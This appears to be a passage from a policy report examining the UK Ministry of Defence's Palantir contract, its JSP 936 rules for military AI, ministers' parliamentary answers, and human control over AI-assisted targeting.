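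An MP also asked whether the ministry had contingency plans in case its Palantir contracts were terminated. Pollard answered on 11 March that the department does not comment on hypothetical scenarios. He could have confirmed that a plan existed without revealing details that might help a supplier.

### The price and Peter Mandelson

Wrigley also objected that Palantir was "hiking up the price". The new agreement is worth 3.2 times as much as the old one and covers the same length of time. Neither Pollard nor the published notices explained the increase.

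However, the comparison may exaggerate the rise, because the ministry was also buying from Palantir outside the 2022 agreement. Colbert found that it spent £196 million with the company from April 2021 to 2026, or roughly £39 million a year. The new figure of £80 million a year is about double that. The ministry could also spend more than the headline sum this time.

Cartlidge asked whether Palantir's connection to Peter Mandelson gave the company access that British competitors lacked. Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, a firm in which Mandelson held shares. In February 2025 Mandelson, then ambassador in Washington, accompanied Keir Starmer on a visit to Palantir there. Pollard repeatedly said that Mandelson had no influence and that the decision was Healey's alone. Julian Smith, a Conservative, responded that the issue was the run-up to the decision rather than the decision itself.

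Pollard referred questions about minutes of the Washington visit to Downing Street. The next day Lord Coaker, the defence minister in the Lords, said nobody had taken any. He described the visit as routine, with a short presentation and a tour. In his answer of 17 February, Pollard said that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part in the procurement. Nothing in these exchanges shows that Mandelson affected the award, but without minutes it is hard to check what was discussed. Pollard promised the government would publish the papers the Commons had demanded.

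### Owning data and knowing how to use it

In the Lords on 11 February, Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, accepted for the sake of argument that the data would remain under British control, but he was concerned that the skill of using it for AI would lie with Palantir and its proprietary software. He asked whether the ministry was handing an outside company a skill that the country ought to keep for itself.

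Lord Coaker replied that the data was sovereign, stayed in the UK and could not move without consent. Pollard had given the same assurance the day before. This assurance addresses theft or leakage, but Fox had asked about dependence. If the agreement ended, the ministry would keep its records but lose the software that connects them, along with much of the expertise needed to run it. The ministry's own notice supports Fox's concern, since it says that only Palantir has the "design familiarity and technical expertise" to support the system fully.

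Palantir's forward deployed engineers, who work inside customers' organisations, supply some of that expertise. In May an MP asked what ministry data they could see. In his answer of 22 May, UK Parliament's *Palantir: Disclosure of Information* (2026), Pollard said they have access only to what their tasks require, under permissions the ministry controls. His definition of sovereign data therefore allows a supplier's staff to work with some of it. He did not say what kinds of data the engineers' tasks involve.

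Ownership is also less clear for AI than for ordinary records. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the ministry's standard contract terms do not cover training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Palantir agreement might have special terms that do, but outsiders cannot check. The ministry had 90 days by law to publish the contract or state why it was withholding it. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reported on 12 November that it had done neither, that an official blamed an "admin error", and that a redacted copy the ministry had promised "imminently" had not appeared.

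### Opening the market to British firms

In June, the science and technology committee called Palantir's role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026). It also asked the government to explain the defence award. By the autumn the government was reportedly looking for British alternatives to the company, including for its health service contract.

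In defence, ministers have mainly tried to make it easier for smaller firms to sell to the armed forces. Pollard told MPs in February about a new Defence Office for Small Business Growth, which helps AI companies new to defence win contracts. UK Defence Innovation, launched in July 2025, has £400 million a year to fund and expand UK-based companies in AI and other fields. In March 2026 the government told departments to favour British AI suppliers, and in April the ministry opened a three-month fast track for buying software and AI.

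The clearest result so far is in the Army's ASGARD programme. CSIS puts the value of its decision-software framework at £900 million and reports that half of the 26 suppliers are small or medium-sized British firms. A place on a framework lets a company compete for orders but does not guarantee any. RAID offers even less certainty. Its first partners include the British engineering company Rowden, but the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* warns that its "Industry Front Door", where firms can submit ideas, is not a route to a contract.

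Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to show that Palantir led a review of how the ministry buys software, with five other members of a council of defence suppliers. Palantir's UK head, Louis Mosley, presented the results to Pollard in February, the same month as the urgent question. Officials rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. Some of the others, such as reducing paperwork, would help small companies. But the review also proposed letting the ministry expand "proven contracts without new competitions", which would help companies that already have contracts.

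The current agreement ends in March 2029. A British company hoping to replace Palantir then would face the same rebuilding, accreditation and retraining that the ministry gave as reasons not to switch in 2025. Pollard has not said how the ministry will make these easier.

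## Safety checks and human responsibility for military AI

When MPs ask whether military AI is safe, Pollard usually refers them to JSP 936, the ministry's internal rules for developing and using it. The rules are detailed and many are compulsory, but when the ministry published them in November 2024, it called them in many ways an "ideal end state" that it could not yet fully meet. They also set no minimum for how much time or information an officer needs before approving an attack.

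### The five principles

JSP 936 puts into practice the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), a policy that the Conservative government published alongside the Defence AI Strategy. The policy has five ethical principles:

- human-centricity: teams must assess how a system will affect people, for better or worse, throughout its life
- responsibility: identifiable people must answer for what a system does and have defined ways to control it
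- understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role
- bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act to reduce the risk of unexpected bias or harm
- reliability: the ministry must be able to show that a system is reliable, robust and secure

The ministry does not list which kinds of system comply with the principles. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is. Teams have to balance the principles against one another and against military needs, so a lot depends on who assesses each case and who can reject a system.

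### From proposal to use

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), to give JSP 936 its title, covers software that recognises targets or supports command decisions as well as language models in human resources. It leaves out search engines and, where the risk is low, office tools such as Microsoft Copilot. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. A project goes through roughly five stages:

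1. Proposal. The team takes legal advice, identifies everyone the system could affect, including the targets of attacks, and assesses the ethical risks. It repeats the assessment if the project changes materially.
2. Rating. The project receives a risk rating from minor to critical, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Senior leaders review the risks and keep evidence for their decisions.
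3. Approval. The rating determines who must approve the project.
4. Testing. Developers test the system across the conditions it will face, including unusual ones, and show that it behaves safely outside them. For machine learning, a separate team checks the model on data kept apart from the training data.
5. Use. Staff monitor the system's performance. If it behaves outside acceptable limits, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

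| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The command or agency responsible for the project |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary or, by exception, ministers |

Weapons that use AI get "special attention" under these rules, but they do not automatically go to ministers. Pollard or another minister would see a targeting tool only if it had one of the top two ratings and officials also treated it as an exception.

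The rating measures the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. A team could therefore lower a targeting tool's rating by promising that an officer will check every recommendation, before anyone has shown that officers catch its mistakes. The ministry has not released its ethical risk assessment toolkit to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams created with the ministry's research laboratory. As a result, outsiders cannot see how teams make these judgements.

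### The officers responsible for the rules

Every command and agency must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader who makes sure it has the staff, training and procedures to follow the rules. Each organisation must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that can withstand an audit. The officers do not build, test or certify AI systems and can delegate much of their work to specialists, so the statement does not mean that the officer has personally checked any particular system.

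The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements from the first year. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. The ministry judged that responsible AI was at a "formative stage" overall. Every statement mentioned a shortage of suitably qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Officials were still turning the general policy into instructions for particular uses.

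The ministry also concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity. This is harder to accept because it relies on the organisations' self-assessments. The report has no figures for the systems they assessed, the cases that reached ministers or the projects they stopped. Its summary includes a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version has no section setting them out.

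An AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, provides some outside scrutiny. Its members include people from academia, industry and civil society, some of them critical of the ministry. By October 2025 the panel had met ten times and reviewed some real cases, but its role is advisory.

### Pollard's answers on safeguards

Pollard's answers mostly describe the rules and contain little about results. In his May 2025 answer on routine operations, Pollard also said that existing processes ensure that all military capabilities are safe, effective and lawful. He did not answer the other half of the question, on policy work. The ministry had a way to find out more about this, because JSP 936 requires staff to label documents that they produce with AI. JSP 936 itself includes such a label, which discloses that AI helped with the cover page and foreword. If other teams do the same, officials could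 count at least some of the policy papers produced with AI.

The next month, an MP asked what assessment Pollard had made of "non-deterministic" AI in training simulations and planning exercises. A non-deterministic system can give different answers to the same question, as large language models often do. If a staff college runs two teams through the same simulated battle and the software behaves differently each time, it is hard to tell whether the second team did better or just had an easier opponent.

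In his answer of 25 June, *Armed Forces* (2025), Pollard said that the ministry may use such systems and that he expected these exercises to need "robust assurance" to keep results valid and repeatable. He did not say whether anyone had made an assessment or how repeatable the results must be. He also said that JSP 936 ensures the ministry's legal, ethical and safety obligations "are always fulfilled for all AI use cases". This claim is stronger than the document supports, because its cover note tells teams that cannot yet meet the requirements to plan a route to compliance.

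On 3 July 2025 Pollard answered a parliamentary question about whether he had assessed the cyber security risks of relying more on AI. He said that the ministry monitors AI for both opportunity and risk, and that its AI, security and policy teams work closely together. He did not confirm that an assessment existed or name any risks. JSP 936 lists several, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and inputs designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The ministry had already published both of these risks, so Pollard could have mentioned them without revealing secrets.

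Pollard gave the broadest assurance during Commons exchanges on Palantir on 10 February 2026. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, said that AI companies could "bamboozle" ministers and asked for robust safeguards. Pollard replied that safeguards were "already" in place around the use of AI in the ministry's decision-making. This was true in that JSP 936 was in force, but he did not name a safeguard or give evidence that any worked. Butler's concern was also about suppliers, and the ministry had acknowledged in a report four months earlier that some of its organisations lacked the maturity to be "intelligent customers" of AI.

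Pollard has described specific safeguards for a less sensitive system but has given no comparable detail about the Digital Targeting Web. In April 2026 an MP asked about the safety of drones that use AI to spot explosives. *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026) records Pollard's reply that trained staff keep control over decisions to identify and neutralise a device. The project also separates the AI from the drone's controls and from the munitions that destroy explosives, which puts a barrier between a software error and an explosion.

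### Human control of weapons

In the Commons on 30 June 2025, Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours asked Pollard whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records Pollard's reply that compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, was "absolutely essential". When Campbell-Savours asked for specific measures to prevent harm, Pollard mentioned talks at the UN and elsewhere. He did not say whether the existing rules were adequate.

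In a written answer on 4 February 2026, Pollard told the UK Parliament that AI could improve the speed, accuracy and consistency of several stages of targeting, but that this did not reduce the need for "robust human judgement". He added that people cannot delegate responsibility for the use of force to machines. He was answering an MP who had asked what assessment the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit had made of AI in targeting, but he did not mention one. On 2 March, in *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he promised "human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use the ministry makes of AI in those systems.

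On 10 March an MP asked whether the ministry could legally require AI companies under contract to operate fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard replied on 23 April, in *Armed Forces* (2026), that the ministry does not compel companies outside contracts and that it "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without "context appropriate human involvement". The last phrase comes from the ministry's 2022 policy, and how much Pollard ruled out depends on what it means.

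Under JSP 936, a team must state where people exercise control over a system and who is accountable for it in each setting where the ministry will use it. The 2025 report on the senior officers adds that the right kind of human involvement depends on each person's legal duties and can occur during development, testing or use. Neither document requires a person to approve each attack. An officer might decide in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target, and then let it select individual targets. That could count as human involvement if the ministry judged it appropriate to the context. Pollard's April answer therefore does not rule out every weapon that selects its own targets.

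Such flexibility is useful when a ship faces a salvo of missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to shoot them down, too little time for someone to approve each shot. But the same wording covers attacks on buildings, where the risk to civilians is much greater.

In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* (2022), British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign said it was significant that the government had recognised a line that machines should not cross, but that the policy lacked detail. That September, a member of the House of Lords asked Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, what operational guidance officers would get on the phrase (Goldie's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022)). A witness later told a UK Parliament committee that the concept might gain support abroad but still needed to be worked out.

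Barrientos reports in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* that Al Carns, as armed forces minister, suggested there might be exceptional circumstances for removing humans from targeting decisions. Pollard has not said this in any of the answers above.

### Two minutes to decide

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the rules would help an officer under pressure. During a war, a language model at a headquarters reads drone reports and intercepted messages, then ranks twenty possible targets. It ranks a farmhouse first and describes it as an enemy command post. Vehicles are about to leave, and the officer has two minutes to decide whether to approve a missile strike.

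This is close to what the ministry plans for the Digital Targeting Web, which would support decisions by "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", according to an account quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

Most of the safeguards in JSP 936 apply before the two minutes begin. By then the ministry must have rated the risk, taken legal advice, tested the model and trained the officer. JSP 936 also warns that a language model can produce believable errors that lead people into bad decisions. But two of the most useful precautions are only recommendations: teams "should" identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and an expert "should" check AI output that supports risky decisions.

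If the officer approves the strike, the ministry has formal approval, because an authorised person accepted the recommendation and is answerable for it. To make an informed judgement, the officer also needs to know why the model identified the farmhouse as a command post, how old the reports are, whether any source disagrees and who else may be inside. Two minutes could be enough if staff studied the building the day before and the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, but it is too short to go through the footage and messages for the first time.

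Repetition makes this harder. Suppose one in twenty of the model's recommendations is wrong, and an officer handles one recommendation every two minutes. The officer will see a wrong one about every forty minutes, usually after a long run of correct ones, and it may look just as convincing. Critics raised a similar concern at a hearing in Washington in September, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

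The ministry could measure the problem by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. JSP 936 already tells teams to set acceptance criteria for how people use a system, so a project could adopt a pass mark for this test, though the rules don't require one.

### The campaigners' objection

Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a group that monitors harm from explosive weapons, objected to the Digital Targeting Web as soon as Healey announced it. The Morning Star's *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence 'more opaque, less accountable'* (2025) quotes Overton's warning that such systems "collapse the gap between surveillance and strike". Overton thought this would erase lines of accountability and protections for civilians, and make violence "more opaque, less accountable, and increasingly automated".

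The objection is that, after a mistaken strike, investigators may be unable to work out why the software recommended the target. They may also struggle to decide who was at fault, since the developers, the people who approved the system and the officer all contributed to the result. Secrecy makes both problems worse. Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK told the newspaper that transparency about British military operations was declining, and the group said officials regularly refused its information requests about armed drones on national security grounds.

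The ministry's best reply is in JSP 936, which keeps named people responsible at each stage and requires teams to show that there is no gap in accountability. The ministry concedes that it can be impossible to explain an individual output, but argues that testing can still establish how often a system goes wrong and whether the risk is acceptable. Where AI replaces human decisions, a team can try to show that the system is no more dangerous than the people it replaces. Software could also leave a fuller record of a decision than a hurried conversation in a headquarters.

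This answer is reasonable on legal responsibility but weaker on opacity. A bereaved family cannot learn from an average error rate why a missile hit their house. Comparing AI with human decisions also requires good data on how many civilians the old methods harmed. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If that is right, the ministry lacks the baseline it needs to show that AI targeting is safer.

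*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after its introduction. The rise does not prove that AI was the cause, and current systems are far more capable, but it is a good reason to ask for measurements before accepting Pollard's statement that AI can make targeting more accurate.

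### Rules still to come

The ministry promised frameworks on dependable and responsible AI in the DIP, but neither had appeared publicly by early December 2026. Healey and the Ministry of Defence's senior leaders had listed developing a "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI" among the work ahead in their letter of 10 June, three weeks before the plan. They also wanted to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate any model from any supplier quickly. Such tests could ease the shortage of experts, though they would not measure how well an officer uses the model under pressure.

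The Defence AI Centre's newer AI Practitioner's Handbook takes developers and suppliers through the life of a system and explains how to manage the risks at each stage, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, two years after the current edition, but no revised version had been found by early December.
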